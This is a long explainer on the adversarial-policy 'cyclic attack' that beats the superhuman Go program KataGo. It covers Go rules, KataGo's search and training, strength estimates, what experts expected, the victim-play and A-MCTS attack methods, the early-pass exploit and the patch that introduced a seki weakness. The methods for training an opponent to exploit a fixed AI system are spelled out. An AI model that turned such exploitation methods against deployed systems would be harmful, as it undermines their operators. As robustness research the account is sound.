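# The cyclic attack on superhuman Go programs, and why experts did not see it coming

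## Go, KataGo and what superhuman play means

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go, and in ordinary games it is far stronger than any human. In late 2022 researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary won by getting KataGo to connect its stones into a ring and then capturing the whole ring, a manoeuvre known as the cyclic attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reported the result. Amateurs and professionals had by then played against KataGo and analysed games with it for years, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

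### Stones, liberties and capture

A Go board is a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on one of the board's 361 intersections, called points. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines (not diagonally) form a connected group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, they capture the whole group, however large, and remove it from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move.

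A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive, meaning it is permanently safe from capture. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it but can place only one stone at a time, and a stone in either eye has no liberties while the group still has one in the other. A group is dead if it cannot make two eyes, escape, or capture the stones around it. It may stay on the board until the end of the game, because the opponent gains nothing by capturing it sooner.

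Two neighbouring opposing groups that each lack two eyes may end up in a race, in which each can survive only by capturing the other. In the simplest cases, players can tell who will win by counting liberties. A group with five liberties beats a group with four, whoever moves first, and if both have four, the player to move wins. A player who miscounts by one can therefore lose the whole group.

Another rule prevents endless repetition by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. It comes up mostly in a ko, a shape in which the players could otherwise take turns capturing a single stone forever.

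A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring that Go programs mostly use, players get one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point enclosed only by their stones. White also receives a few points, called komi, for moving second. Wang and colleagues used a komi of 6.5, and the half point prevents draws. Capturing a stone swings the score by two points, because the opponent loses a point and the capturing player gains one. Capturing a group of thirty stones therefore swings it by sixty points, which is enough to decide almost any game.

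Human players stop when the outcome is clear, agree which stones are dead, and remove them before counting. Computers need rules that don't depend on agreement, usually the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count the board exactly as it stands. Suppose White has walled off a thirty-point corner that still contains two dead black stones. Two humans would remove the stones and give White thirty points. Under plain Tromp-Taylor rules, the empty points in the corner touch both colours, so they count for nobody, and Black scores two points for the stones. White has to capture the stones before passing to score the whole corner.

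Wang and colleagues ran their matches under a slightly more lenient version of the rules. Before scoring, it removes enemy stones from areas whose surrounding groups would survive even if their owner passed on every turn. KataGo had trained on this version at least as often as on any other set of rules, and its network receives the rules in force as part of its input.

### Ranks and ratings

A beginner at Go starts at around 30 kyu and moves down in number to 1 kyu as they improve. The next rank is 1 dan, and the dan ranks count up to about 7 dan for the best amateurs and 9 dan on some internet servers. One amateur rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player places before the game starts. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan, and few amateurs are as strong as even a low-ranked professional.

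Researchers use Elo ratings to compare programs with people. The ratings turn game results into numbers, on the assumption that the difference between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player wins. A lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss.

### How KataGo chooses a move

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo's design, which builds on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. To choose a move, KataGo first runs a neural network whose main input is a stack of grids, each with one entry per point of the board. The 2019 version has 18 grids, which mark features such as each player's stones, the last five moves, and the stones of groups with exactly one, two or three liberties. No grid marks higher liberty counts, so the network has to compute them from the stones.

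From this input the network produces two main outputs. The policy network gives every possible move a probability, as a first guess at the good moves. The value network estimates who will win from the current position. (Despite their separate names, they are two ends of one network with shared layers.) KataGo can play using the policy network alone, which the studies call playing with one visit, or without search.

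Normally, though, KataGo searches. It builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. For each addition it starts at the current position and walks down the tree, and at every step it follows the move with the highest total of

V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here V is the average evaluation of the positions already examined beyond that move, from the point of view of the player choosing it. P is the probability the policy network assigns to the move, n is the number of times the search has taken it, and N is the sum of n over all the moves at that point. Once the walk leaves the known tree, KataGo adds the new position, runs the network on it, and updates the averages along the path. Its number of visits is the number of positions it examines this way before moving.

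An example with made-up numbers shows how the formula divides the search effort. After 100 visits, move A has 97 visits, an average evaluation of 0.60 and a policy probability of 0.5. Move B has 3 visits, an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.2. The totals are about 0.66 for A and 1.05 for B, so the search tries B next. If the policy network instead gave B a probability of 0.002, B's total would be about 0.51, and the search would not try B again for about 35,000 visits, assuming the averages stayed the same. Search can correct the network's mistakes only in the lines it examines, and the network's own outputs largely determine which lines it examines.

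When KataGo has used all its visits, it chooses a move based on how often the search explored each one. In serious play, it usually chooses the most visited move.

### How self-play trains the network

KataGo started from random moves and used no human games. It played against itself, and each recorded position supplied two targets for training.

The policy network learns to imitate the search. If it gave a move a probability of 10 per cent, and the search then spent 400 of 1,000 visits on that move, training pushes the probability towards 40 per cent. (Wu first subtracts the visits that the program spent only on exploration.) The value network learns from the end of the game: every recorded position gets the label "win" or "loss" for the player whose turn it was. Wu combined the two into one quantity that training makes as small as possible,

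L = −1.5 × Σ z log ẑ − Σ π log π̂ + a small penalty on large weights

where z is the actual result and ẑ the predicted one, while π is the search's distribution over moves and π̂ the policy network's. The logarithms punish confident errors hardest. A network that gave 50 per cent to a win that never came pays 0.69 before the factor of 1.5, and one that gave it 99 per cent pays 4.6. A better network then guides a better search, which supplies better targets for the next round.

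A win or loss gives the network little information about the hundreds of moves that led to it. Wu therefore also trained the network to predict the final score and which player would own each point at the end. If KataGo lost because it misjudged one corner, the error in its ownership prediction identifies that corner. Wu also saved computing time by searching thoroughly on only a quarter of the turns, with 600 and later 1,000 visits, and playing the rest quickly. Only the thoroughly searched turns supplied training data.

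A program that trained only on the moves it rated highest would learn about a narrow range of positions, so Wu added variety in several ways. He mixed random noise into the policy at the start of each thorough search. In 5 per cent of games Black got a handicap or some other adjusted start, another 5 per cent had deliberately odd openings, and in 2.5 per cent of positions the program branched off to try an alternative move. The variety still came from the network's own suggestions and from chance. The same program played both sides of every game, and neither side searched for the other's particular errors.

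The original training run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. Wu roughly labelled the network as strong professional level within two days and superhuman after about a week, both with 1,600 visits. A later, separate run lasted 157 days, and volunteers then used their own computers to continue training from its strongest networks. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked, the strongest with a reliable rating in 2022, had been trained on about 57 million games.

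### What "superhuman" rests on

Wang and colleagues estimated the 2022 network's strength through a chain of comparisons, because no series of matches against top professionals had established it. ELF OpenGo, a program from Facebook, had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. They therefore assumed that ELF, with 80,000 visits a move, would beat the best human at least nine times in ten, and placed it 400 points above the top human rating of the time, which was 3,845. A later version of ELF was about 150 points stronger, and the best network of Wu's 2019 paper was at least as strong as that version. They therefore rated the 2019 network, with the same 80,000 visits, at 4,395.

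From there they worked downwards. They estimated that cutting the 2019 network to 1,600 visits lowers its rating by 834 points. The 2022 network, playing without search, won 27 of 3,200 games against that reduced opponent, which puts it another 823 points lower, at 2,738, the level of a weak professional. They then used games between KataGo networks to measure how much search adds, and called the 2022 network superhuman when it used more than 128 visits.

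*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits. It compares the rating of a newer network, from December 2023, with the highest human rating on record.

| Player | Visits per move | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 KataGo network | 1 (no search) | 2,738 |
| 2022 KataGo network | 8 | 3,063 |
| 2022 KataGo network | 512 | 4,500 |
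| 2022 KataGo network | 4,096 | about 5,120 |
| December 2023 KataGo network | 64 | 3,951 |
| Highest human rating on record (May 2024) | – | 3,877 |

The two thresholds are consistent. Elo rises by a roughly constant amount with every doubling of visits, so a line between the estimates for 8 and 512 visits puts the 2022 network at about 3,780 with 64 visits and 4,020 with 128. The best human's rating is between those two values. However, this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Tseng and colleagues built on the figure of 2,738 from the earlier study. An error in that figure would shift both thresholds.

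Such an error is quite possible. Wang and colleagues point out that 20 wins in 20 games are compatible with a true win rate of only 83 per cent, and with that figure at the start of the chain every KataGo rating would drop by about 120 points. As a check they looked at KGS, an internet Go server, where KataGo bots without search rank among the hundred best European players. But people play less carefully there than in tournaments, and some may cheat. I would not be surprised

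 if the true threshold lay at half or double the published figures. The verdict on 4,096 visits, the setting of many of the later experiments, is much safer. Tseng and colleagues rated a close descendant of the 2022 network at 5,017 with that much search, 107 points below its parent. That leaves the parent around 1,250 points above the best human on record, and no reasonable correction to the start of the chain closes such a gap.

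### Exploitability and non-transitivity

An Elo rating describes how well a player does against the opponents it has met. To measure its worst case, researchers use exploitability, which is the expected result of the best possible opponent against that player, minus the value of the game (the result if both sides play perfectly).

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, draws are excluded, and the players alternate colours, two perfect players would each average 0.5, because the same colour would always win. A player's exploitability is how far above 0.5 the best possible opponent would score against it, so it can be at most 0.5. One adversary won 97.3 per cent of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, which means KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.473 (0.973 − 0.5). The win rate comes from 1,000 games, so chance could move these figures by about 0.01 either way.

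The figure is "at least" because a better adversary may exist. To find the exact figure, researchers would have to work out the best reply to KataGo in every position that could arise, going back from the end of the game to the first move. They have done this for some small games, but Go has about 10^172 possible positions, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36. In practice, researchers can only train an opponent and see how often it wins. If it wins often, the player is exploitable, but if it fails, a better search might still find an opponent that succeeds.

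A player can have a high rating and still be highly exploitable when a game is non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. Three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively would all earn the same Elo rating, which predicts even matches, although in each pairing the same player always wins. In a club where one member always plays rock and all the others always play scissors, the rock player wins every game and has the highest rating. A newcomer who always plays paper beats the rock player every time and loses to everybody else.

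## What was expected of Go programs before November 2022

The claim that no expert foresaw the cyclic attack could be about any of three predictions:

- Somebody could find an exploit of some kind in a program like KataGo.
- Go programs misjudge stones that form a ring.
- A player can get the program to form a ring, and can win that way in almost every game.

Before November 2022, many people believed that Go programs could be exploited. David Wu, KataGo's developer, says he had already seen programs misjudge rings of stones. But nobody seems to have predicted that a player could force a ring and win with it at will.

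In its weakest form, the claim that Go programs can be exploited is trivial. Go is too complex for any program to play perfectly, so a perfect opponent would beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues accept this but add that self-play tends to find the easy exploits first, and that training then removes them. People disagreed about whether anyone could find a large remaining exploit with reasonable effort and use it to win without being the better Go player.

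### Why self-play might have made KataGo robust

Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player game like Go is a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. The oldest work that Wang and colleagues cite for this, from 1951, is about fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the average of the opponent's past play. If two players do this in rock-paper-scissors, the share of rounds in which each player chooses each option approaches one third, and no opponent can beat that mixture in the long run.

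KataGo learns differently, because its current network plays both sides. A program that learned rock-paper-scissors by always switching to the best reply to its own latest version would go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. At every stage, an opponent who knew its current choice could beat it. KataGo changes much more gradually, but the proofs about averages do not cover it. Wang and colleagues also cite 2019 work by Balduzzi and others, according to which self-play may never settle down in non-transitive games.

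KataGo might still be safe if good Go players rarely form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Czarnecki and others argued in 2020 that real-world games like Go become more transitive, with fewer such cycles, as skill increases. They compared these games to spinning tops, which are wide in the middle, where many styles of play beat one another in cycles, and narrow at the upper end, where the better player wins. A program might therefore go through cycles early in its training and leave them behind as it improved. This argument is reasonable for matches between strong players, but it has much less bearing on an opponent that beats KataGo and loses to nearly everybody else, because such an opponent is far below the upper end.

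Other people expected robustness to come with scale. Adam Gleave, who managed Wang and colleagues' project, described this view in a Reddit thread that xutw21 had started about the first version of their paper. The thread dates from early November 2022, and He (2022) mentioned the discussion on the technology site Synced on 2 November. Gleave wrote that he had spoken to many believers in scaling who thought that once a network reached human level in typical cases, it would have learned the right concepts and would be as robust as a human.

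KataGo also looked like an unusually hard target. In Go one player's gain is the other's loss, so in self-play the network loses a game whenever its opponent punishes a mistake, and training can correct that mistake. (A related method, training on deliberately misleading images, gives image classifiers some protection.) Gleave wrote that the team chose KataGo partly for this reason. An opponent also has to beat KataGo's search, which with no limit would eventually try every move and play perfectly. No practical amount of search comes close to that, but it was a reason to expect more visits to help.

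### Earlier exploits

Researchers already had evidence, however, that neural networks fail in odd ways. They had known since about 2014 that tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. In 2020 Gleave and others extended the idea to programs that choose actions. Their attacker was a second player in the same environment and could not directly alter what the other program saw. It trained against a fixed opponent until it found a way to make that opponent fail. Gleave and his colleagues called this an adversarial policy, a way of playing that wins by causing one particular opponent's mistakes rather than by general skill.

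Their opponents were simulated humanoid robots that performed below human level. Wang and colleagues note that in such environments an adversary can often win just by causing small changes in the other player's actions. Go has no obvious equivalent of a robot leaning slightly too far, because a move is either on one point or on another. A sceptic could therefore accept the result for robots and still expect a strong Go program to resist such an attack.

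The researcher Vojtěch Kovařík later recalled that he had expected exploits of this kind ever since AlphaZero came out. In 2018 he and his colleagues had found a way to exploit AlphaZero at Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a small grid and try to get four in a row. He cited the project to show that he was not speaking only from hindsight. It does support his recollection, though a weakness in such a small game was little guide to how hard it would be to find one in Go.

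The closest precedent in Go itself came from Timbers and others at DeepMind, who attacked an in-house copy of AlphaZero. They called their method approximate best response because it approximates the strongest possible opponent of one fixed player. The attacking program trained much as AlphaZero does, but its search used the opponent's network to predict the opponent's moves. As the program improved, it faced opponents that searched more. It won 90 per cent of its games against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent against AlphaZero with 800 visits, so the exploitability of the two versions was at least 0.40 and 0.15.

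Wang and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits was at least as strong as a top-200 professional, and may have been superhuman. They describe the work by Timbers and others as concurrent with their own, but the first version of that paper appeared in 2020, so researchers could have known of it well before the attack on KataGo. It does not seem to have revealed the weakness involving circular groups, though. Gleave looked at a final board in an early version and thought it did not look like the result of capturing a large circular group.

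### What people told Gleave

When Gleave started looking for exploits in KataGo, a number of people told him he was wasting his time. He later recalled that about half of them thought he was extremely unlikely to find one, while the rest thought that exploits obviously existed and that there was no point in demonstrating one. Most people on both sides were very confident. He regretted not having carried out even an informal survey.

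This is one man's memory of the people who happened to comment on his project, so it cannot show how opinion was divided among researchers in general. A survey would have helped. There were confident believers, though. In the discussion below *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer from February 2023, a member of the team reported that some specialists in systems with several learning agents regard the failure of simple self-play as textbook material.

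Gleave had thought that KataGo very probably had exploits, but he was unsure whether anyone could find them easily. He knew of results in which image classifiers became more robust with more training data. The experiments partly changed his mind, and he came to think that scale improves robustness less than he had believed.

### Weaknesses that players already knew

Go players and programmers already knew of several specific weaknesses in Go programs, which Wang and colleagues list in an appendix. Wu had patched KataGo against most of them.

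The ladder is often the first tactic a beginner learns. A group in atari extends by one stone and gains a second liberty. The attacker fills one of the two, and the group is in atari again, one step further along a diagonal. This can go on for dozens of moves. The group dies if it runs into the edge of the board or enemy stones, but if it reaches a friendly stone it escapes and leaves the attacker with weak stones all along the way. Each move is nearly forced, but the outcome depends on the far side of the board, and programs can misjudge it even with thousands of visits. Wu added a hand-written routine that reads ladders and passes the result to the network as part of its input.

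Some ladder mistakes remained after the patch. In the forum thread *KataGo Ladder Blindness* (2021), a player posted a ladder that KataGo had got wrong. Someone who replied attributed the mistake to a deep tactic involving a ladder breaker, a stone that lets the fleeing group escape, and considered it a misreading, not exactly a blind spot.

Programs also had trouble counting the liberties of very large groups. They occasionally failed to detect that one side could capture such a group on the next move, in positions that an intermediate player would judge correctly. Leela Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design, had this problem, and a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* points to examples in the program's issue tracker. Wu included liberty counts in the input to KataGo's network. He wrote on a Go forum that, as far as he could tell, blind spots of this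 kind went away entirely if a network received the counts. But KataGo's counts stop at three, so they do not show who would win a longer race between two large groups.

The Flying Dagger is a corner opening sequence that players associate with the professional Mi Yuting. It has many rare shapes and unusual moves, and it branches so much that self-play explored too few of its lines. In the Reddit thread, Wu wrote that Leela Zero, ELF and probably other programs greatly misjudged many of these lines, and that an experienced human who had learned them could exploit the programs. He protected KataGo by manually adding a large collection of variations to its training, and thought it would probably still be vulnerable otherwise. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack project's website, offers some support for that guess. The researchers later trained their own network without those positions,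 and the weakness appears to have come back.

This is the closest precedent for the cyclic attack, since a human could study a superhuman program's mistakes and exploit them. But the human had to get the program into one particular opening and remember the right moves. Wang and colleagues consider the weakness with rings unusual because it affects programs even when they search a lot, reliably decides the game, and does not depend on an exact sequence or position.

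In mirror Go, one player copies each of the other's moves on the opposite side of the board. Programs do not usually train against it, and Wang and colleagues report no patch for it. Mirror Go does not win reliably, because the program usually finds a good move during the game that happens to break the symmetry.

Players found smaller errors too. In *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?* (2019), one player described a game in which Leela Zero put its chance of winning as high as 90 per cent and missed the danger of filling one of its own liberties, even with 10,000 visits. In *a rare katago l&d issue* (2021), another player thought such bugs were getting rarer, but had found a self-play game in which KataGo missed the chance to kill a big group shortly before resigning.

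Wu concluded from cases like these, in the Reddit thread, that AlphaZero's method makes a program superhuman only in positions that resemble the ones it explored in self-play, and that self-play may leave important parts of a game as large as Go unexplored. He guessed that perhaps once in every couple of top professional games, KataGo or another strong program misses a major tactic that the human players judged correctly, even with tens of thousands of visits. The forum member Bill Spight had offered a similar explanation in *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?*. He thought the top programs had no particular skill at local reading and no logic as such, so they could miss an urgent situation if they had never learned to handle it in self-play.

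### A position built by hand

Before Wang and colleagues began the project, their co-author Michael Dennis had constructed an example of such blindness, a position that KataGo plays badly. The team credits this position with inspiring their work.

In this position, Black is to move and has several separate groups, with two empty points between neighbouring ones. Once connected, these groups will surround a large white group on the right. If White plays in a gap, Black must immediately connect the two groups on either side of it. If White plays elsewhere, Black connects any two groups that are still apart. Once all the groups are connected, Black can capture the white group and win. White has no defence, and a human can easily follow this rule. Yet when KataGo plays both sides from this position, Black loses 40 per cent of the games.

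Wang and colleagues suspect that the problem is the length of the task, because a single lapse by Black lets White fill both points of a gap and break through. If White had 20 chances to challenge (a made-up number) and Black answered each one correctly 97.5 per cent of the time, Black would answer all 20 correctly in only about 60 per cent of games (0.975^20 ≈ 0.60).

The position is a limited guide to what an opponent could do to KataGo, because KataGo would have to help build it and it looks nothing like a normal game. Lan and others ran into a related problem in 2022 when they added two carefully chosen moves to a board. KataGo then played badly with fewer than 50 visits, although the moves hardly changed the winning chances it calculated with 800. Wang and colleagues object that the altered record makes it look as if KataGo had chosen a poor move on its previous turn. They also say that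 an attacker who could dictate the opponent's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign. Both pieces of work found positions that KataGo misplays, but left open whether an opponent could reach one using only its own legal moves.

### Did anyone know about rings?

Wang and colleagues write that they were unaware of the weakness with rings until they had trained the adversary that exploits it, and that nobody knew it could be exploited consistently. Yet their appendix of known failures includes ring-shaped groups, under the name "cyclic topology", and they say the list draws largely on discussion with Wu. This is partly because they added the appendix in the paper's second version, which also introduced the cyclic attack. The list therefore reflects what Wu could tell them once they had an attack to show him, and is not evidence of an earlier warning.

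After the attack became public, Wu wrote on a Go forum that he had tested ELF and Leela Zero a couple of years earlier, and that both had a lot of trouble with rings. He compared this weakness to the one with ladders. He thought the new thing was that somebody had made a program that automatically played for such positions. If his memory is right, at least one expert knew before the attack that Go programs misjudge rings.

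He connected the weakness with a shape that players call the two-headed dragon. Normally, an eye does not help a group live if the stones around it are not securely connected, because the opponent can threaten some of them and force the owner to fill the eye to save them. Players call such an eye false. In a two-headed dragon, the stones around two such eyes connect in a loop, so the opponent cannot separate them and both eyes are real. A program could mistake this living ring for a dead one. The cyclic attack relies on the opposite error, in which the program treats a ring as safe and lets it die, so someone who knew that programs struggled with two-headed dragons would not necessarily have thought of the attack.

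Wu's comments from early November 2022 suggest that he did not give rings much weight. He wanted to show that superhuman programs play far below human level in some naturally occurring positions. He described the Flying Dagger at length and mentioned lesser examples in other patterns, but he did not mention rings, which would have been an excellent example. KataGo's training also included no positions he had chosen for their rings until mid-December, although he had long since dealt with ladders and the Flying Dagger. He most likely knew of rings as one rare misjudgement among many. He later estimated that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than one game in a thousand.

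No known warning about rings dates from before December 2022. One may exist, perhaps in the issue trackers of Leela Zero or KataGo, where users report such errors. It is therefore doubtful that no expert knew of the weakness, and plausible but unproven that none predicted the attack.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, by contrast, reports that its author had been "utterly certain" that AlphaGo and its successors had a robust grasp of liberties and of living and dead groups, because these concepts are basic to the game. Even after seeing the adversary's wins, the author assumed that no human could copy them. This is also a recollection, but people have less reason to invent a mistake than a successful prediction.

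The Reddit thread also contains a few forecasts of how much search would stop the team's first exploit, in which KataGo passes too early. One commenter thought that a hundred visits a move would make KataGo immune. Gleave thought that enough search might well solve the problem, but expected it to take more like 1,600 visits. Wu wrote that he would not be so surprised if a stronger attack worked against the 1,500 visits then typical of self-play. The cyclic adversary later won nearly all its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

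## November 2022 to January 2023: a trained opponent finds two ways to win

The team that attacked KataGo trained a program to beat one fixed opponent and then studied how it won, rather than starting from a theory about rings of stones. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, a result the team published in November 2022. They then changed KataGo so that it could no longer make this mistake, and repeated the training. The new adversary learned to capture rings, which the team described in a second version of the paper in January 2023.

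### What the attacker could do

Like any other player, the adversary could place a stone or pass. Wang and colleagues also let it run the victim's neural network on any position and see the output, but it could not read the network's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. The victim stayed fixed, as most programs do once their developers have released them, so it could not learn from its defeats.

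Anyone can download KataGo's weights, so the team adopted this restriction voluntarily. With it, the method should also work against a program that an attacker can run but not inspect, such as a commercial one.

A high win rate alone would not have shown that KataGo had a particular weakness, because a copy of KataGo that was trained for longer or searched more could also beat it by simply being a better Go program. The team therefore also recorded how much computing the adversary needed in training and during games. They looked for non-transitivity as well, and both adversaries showed it clearly, since they beat KataGo but even a novice could beat them.

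### Victim-play

In self-play, one network plays both sides and learns from both. The team instead used what they call victim-play, in which the adversary plays every game against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim, and learns only from the positions where it is the adversary's turn to move. They excluded the victim's turns because learning from them would have taught the adversary to imitate KataGo rather than exploit it.

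Most of the rest of the training method came from KataGo's own training program. The adversary's policy network learned to imitate the adversary's own search, which used 600 visits a move, and its value network learned from the results of its games. But the adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the victim's, and needed about a fiftieth of the calculation for each position.

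The team started the adversary's network with random weights. Starting from a copy of KataGo would have broken their own rule about the weights, and they thought a random start would encourage the adversary to explore. A copy might just have become a slightly stronger Go player.

A random player loses almost every game against KataGo, and a network trained only on losses can learn little from the results. KataGo's extra training targets, the final score and the owner of each point, helped because they differ from one lost game to the next. The adversary could therefore learn which stones survive and which areas count before it had won a game.

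The team also trained the adversary on a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers have released networks from throughout its training, so the adversary could begin against an old, weak one. When its win rate rose above 50 per cent, the team replaced the victim with a later network. In the second run, once the adversary could beat the newest network without search, they let that network search with more and more visits.

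### A search that predicts the victim

In victim-play, the adversary's search has to predict the replies of a different program. KataGo's search predicts replies with its own network, which suits self-play because the opponent is the same program. An adversary that did the same would be using a network that plays like a beginner to predict the moves of a very strong player.

Wang and colleagues therefore let the victim's network supply the victim's replies. They call the result Adversarial MCTS, after Monte Carlo tree search, the usual name for KataGo's kind of search. The version they used in training is A-MCTS-S, where the last S stands for "sample". It chooses a move as follows:

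1. The search starts from the current position, in which the adversary is to move.
2. Wherever it is the adversary's turn, the search follows the move with the highest total under KataGo's usual formula, which combines the average evaluation with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. The policy and the evaluations come from the adversary's own network.
3. Wherever it is the victim's turn, the search runs the victim's network and draws a move at random from its policy. If the policy gives a move 70 per cent, the search follows that move about seven times in ten.
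4. When the walk leaves the known tree, the search adds the new position. If the adversary is to move there, its value network evaluates the position, and the search updates the averages along the path.
5. After 600 visits, the adversary chooses among its possible moves according to how often the search explored each one.

Positions where it is the victim's turn do not count towards the averages or the visit numbers, unless the game has ended there. This is presumably because the adversary's network never trains on such positions, so its evaluations of them would be unreliable.

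Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the adversary can set a trap. The adversary is certain to win if the victim ignores the trap, but has only a 2 per cent chance if the victim answers it. A quiet move would give the adversary a 10 per cent chance. An ordinary search assumes that the victim will make its best reply, so once it has found the answer to the trap, it rates the trap at about 2 per cent and chooses the quiet move. But if the victim's policy gives that answer a probability of only 5 per cent, A-MCTS-S rates the trap at about 95 per cent and plays it.

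This prediction is accurate for a victim that plays directly from its policy network, except that KataGo averages its policy over rotated and mirrored copies of the board. A-MCTS-S leaves out this averaging because simulating the victim could then take up to eight times as much computation. A variant called A-MCTS-S++ includes it.

A-MCTS-S predicts less accurately when the victim searches. In the example, the victim's search might find the correct reply nine times out of ten, so the trap would work in only about one game in ten. A-MCTS-S would still estimate the trap's chance of success at 95 per cent, because it underestimates any victim that searches.

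The team addressed this with A-MCTS-R, the recursive version, which runs a complete search for the victim every time the victim has to move inside the adversary's search. With the right settings this models the victim perfectly, although KataGo's search is partly random, so its actual move may still differ. However, it multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. An adversary using 600 visits against a victim using 4,096 needs around 2.5 million simulated visits to choose one move. That was far too much computation for the long training runs, and the team used A-MCTS-R mainly to find out how much a better prediction would help.

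Simulating the victim's search helped a good deal in some cases. Wang and colleagues examined 50 games in which the ring-capturing adversary played against a KataGo victim that used a million visits per move. The adversary lost nine, and a strong player on the team found that in five of those it had been winning until it blundered. A-MCTS-S had chosen the losing move in all five positions. A-MCTS-R found the right move in two of them with only 10 simulated visits for the victim, in three with 100, and in all five with 100,000. Five hand-picked positions are a small sample, but they suggest that even a rough simulation of the victim's search is useful. Simulating 100 visits adds about 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, which is few compared with the victim's million.

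The team also proposed a method that requires less computation, which was to train a copy of the victim's network further to predict the moves that the victim actually plays against the adversary. The adversary could then sample from this copy during games without extra computation. But making the copy requires access to the victim's weights.

### The pass attack

The curriculum for the first run consisted of six KataGo networks, all playing without search, and ended with the strongest one of 2022. The resulting adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against that network when it played without search. Its training took about 92,000 games and 20.4 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day of computing on one Nvidia V100 chip. KataGo's own training had taken nearly 800 times as many GPU-days.

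The adversary's games look absurd to a Go player. The adversary secures one corner and scatters a few stones it could never save across the rest of the board, which it leaves to KataGo. Then it passes, and KataGo passes too, which ends the game. The adversary wins under the computer rules because its leftover stones stop the empty points in KataGo's much larger area from counting. KataGo could have won easily by capturing those stones before passing.

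Wang and colleagues checked 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247, and it won the other three, in which it did not pass. After KataGo's last move, its value network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent and predicted, on average, a win by about 135 points, although KataGo was one move away from losing by 86.

The adversary's much smaller network predicted the scores almost exactly, so the position is not inherently hard for a neural network to evaluate. The team suspects that KataGo's network went wrong because nothing like these games occurs in self-play.

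The weakness was also easy to find. Without search, one of the networks in the curriculum lost every game to a program that placed stones at random. The strongest 2022 network did better, but a program that played random moves around the edge of the board still won 45 per cent of its games as White, mostly because of komi. These crude programs had little success against either network once it used four or more visits.

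The trained adversary, too, could beat KataGo reliably only when KataGo used little or no search. Using A-MCTS-S with 200 visits, it won 100 per cent of games against KataGo without search, but only 15 per cent when KataGo had 8 visits. Giving the adversary more visits did not help. With A-MCTS-R, it won 88 per cent when KataGo had 8 visits but only 8 per cent when KataGo had 16, and by 32 it could not exploit KataGo at all.

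The Reddit commenter who had expected a hundred visits to be enough to defeat the attack was therefore right about this adversary. But it had never trained against a victim that used search, and an adversary that had might have kept winning against more search.

### Was it a real win?

Some Go players doubted that this was a real exploit, because KataGo would have won by a huge margin under human scoring. They attributed the adversary's wins to the scoring rule rather than to a weakness in KataGo.

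Some people also suspected that KataGo had passed because it had learned, or been configured, to behave like a polite human player. KataGo does have an option that encourages it to pass when a game is nearly over, but Wang and colleagues had switched off this and every similar option.

KataGo had also trained on plenty of games under the computer rules. Wu, its developer, told the team that their exact rules had made up a few per cent of its training data. Including games whose rules differed only in ways that should not matter here, such as the treatment of ko, he put the share at 10 or even 20 per cent. Even a few per cent would probably be about a million games.

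KataGo therefore did lose, under rules that it had trained on and that its input specified. The objection is still reasonable if the question is how well KataGo understands Go. KataGo passed too soon under a counting rule that people do not use, and no human opponent could have exploited this in an ordinary game. The team replied that KataGo had never learned how people play, so its safety under human rules was largely luck. They also thought the weakness might have survived for years because people could not use it to win games. Otherwise, somebody would probably have found it and fixed it.

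### The patch

The team then added a rule to KataGo that stops it from passing too early. The patched KataGo may pass only if it has no legal moves outside its pass-alive territory, the area it would keep even if it passed on every later turn. KataGo already had a routine that computes this area.

The patch also forbids moves inside that territory. Otherwise, when KataGo was not allowed to pass, it might have filled in its own safe areas until its groups ran out of liberties and were captured.

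The patch stopped the pass attack. The adversary lost all 1,600 games against the patched network, which confirms that it had been winning only through the early pass. The patch weakened KataGo by only about 30 Elo points. Against the unpatched version, the patched one won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits. However, people would find the patched version tiresome to play against, because it plays on long after the game is decided.

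The patch also created a new weakness. In a position called a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever fills one of them first loses the stones. Both players should leave the position alone and pass if they have no other useful move. The patched KataGo is not allowed to pass, so it has to play the losing move. In one such position, the unpatched network passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched one gives up its stones and loses by 25.5.

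Wang and colleagues trained another adversary, starting from an early KataGo network instead of random weights. It set up one seki after another and consistently beat the patched KataGo, but it lost to the unpatched version. An adversary learns whatever beats the program it trains against, which can include exploiting mistakes that the program's trainers have just introduced. The team therefore had to test any later attack on the unpatched KataGo as well.

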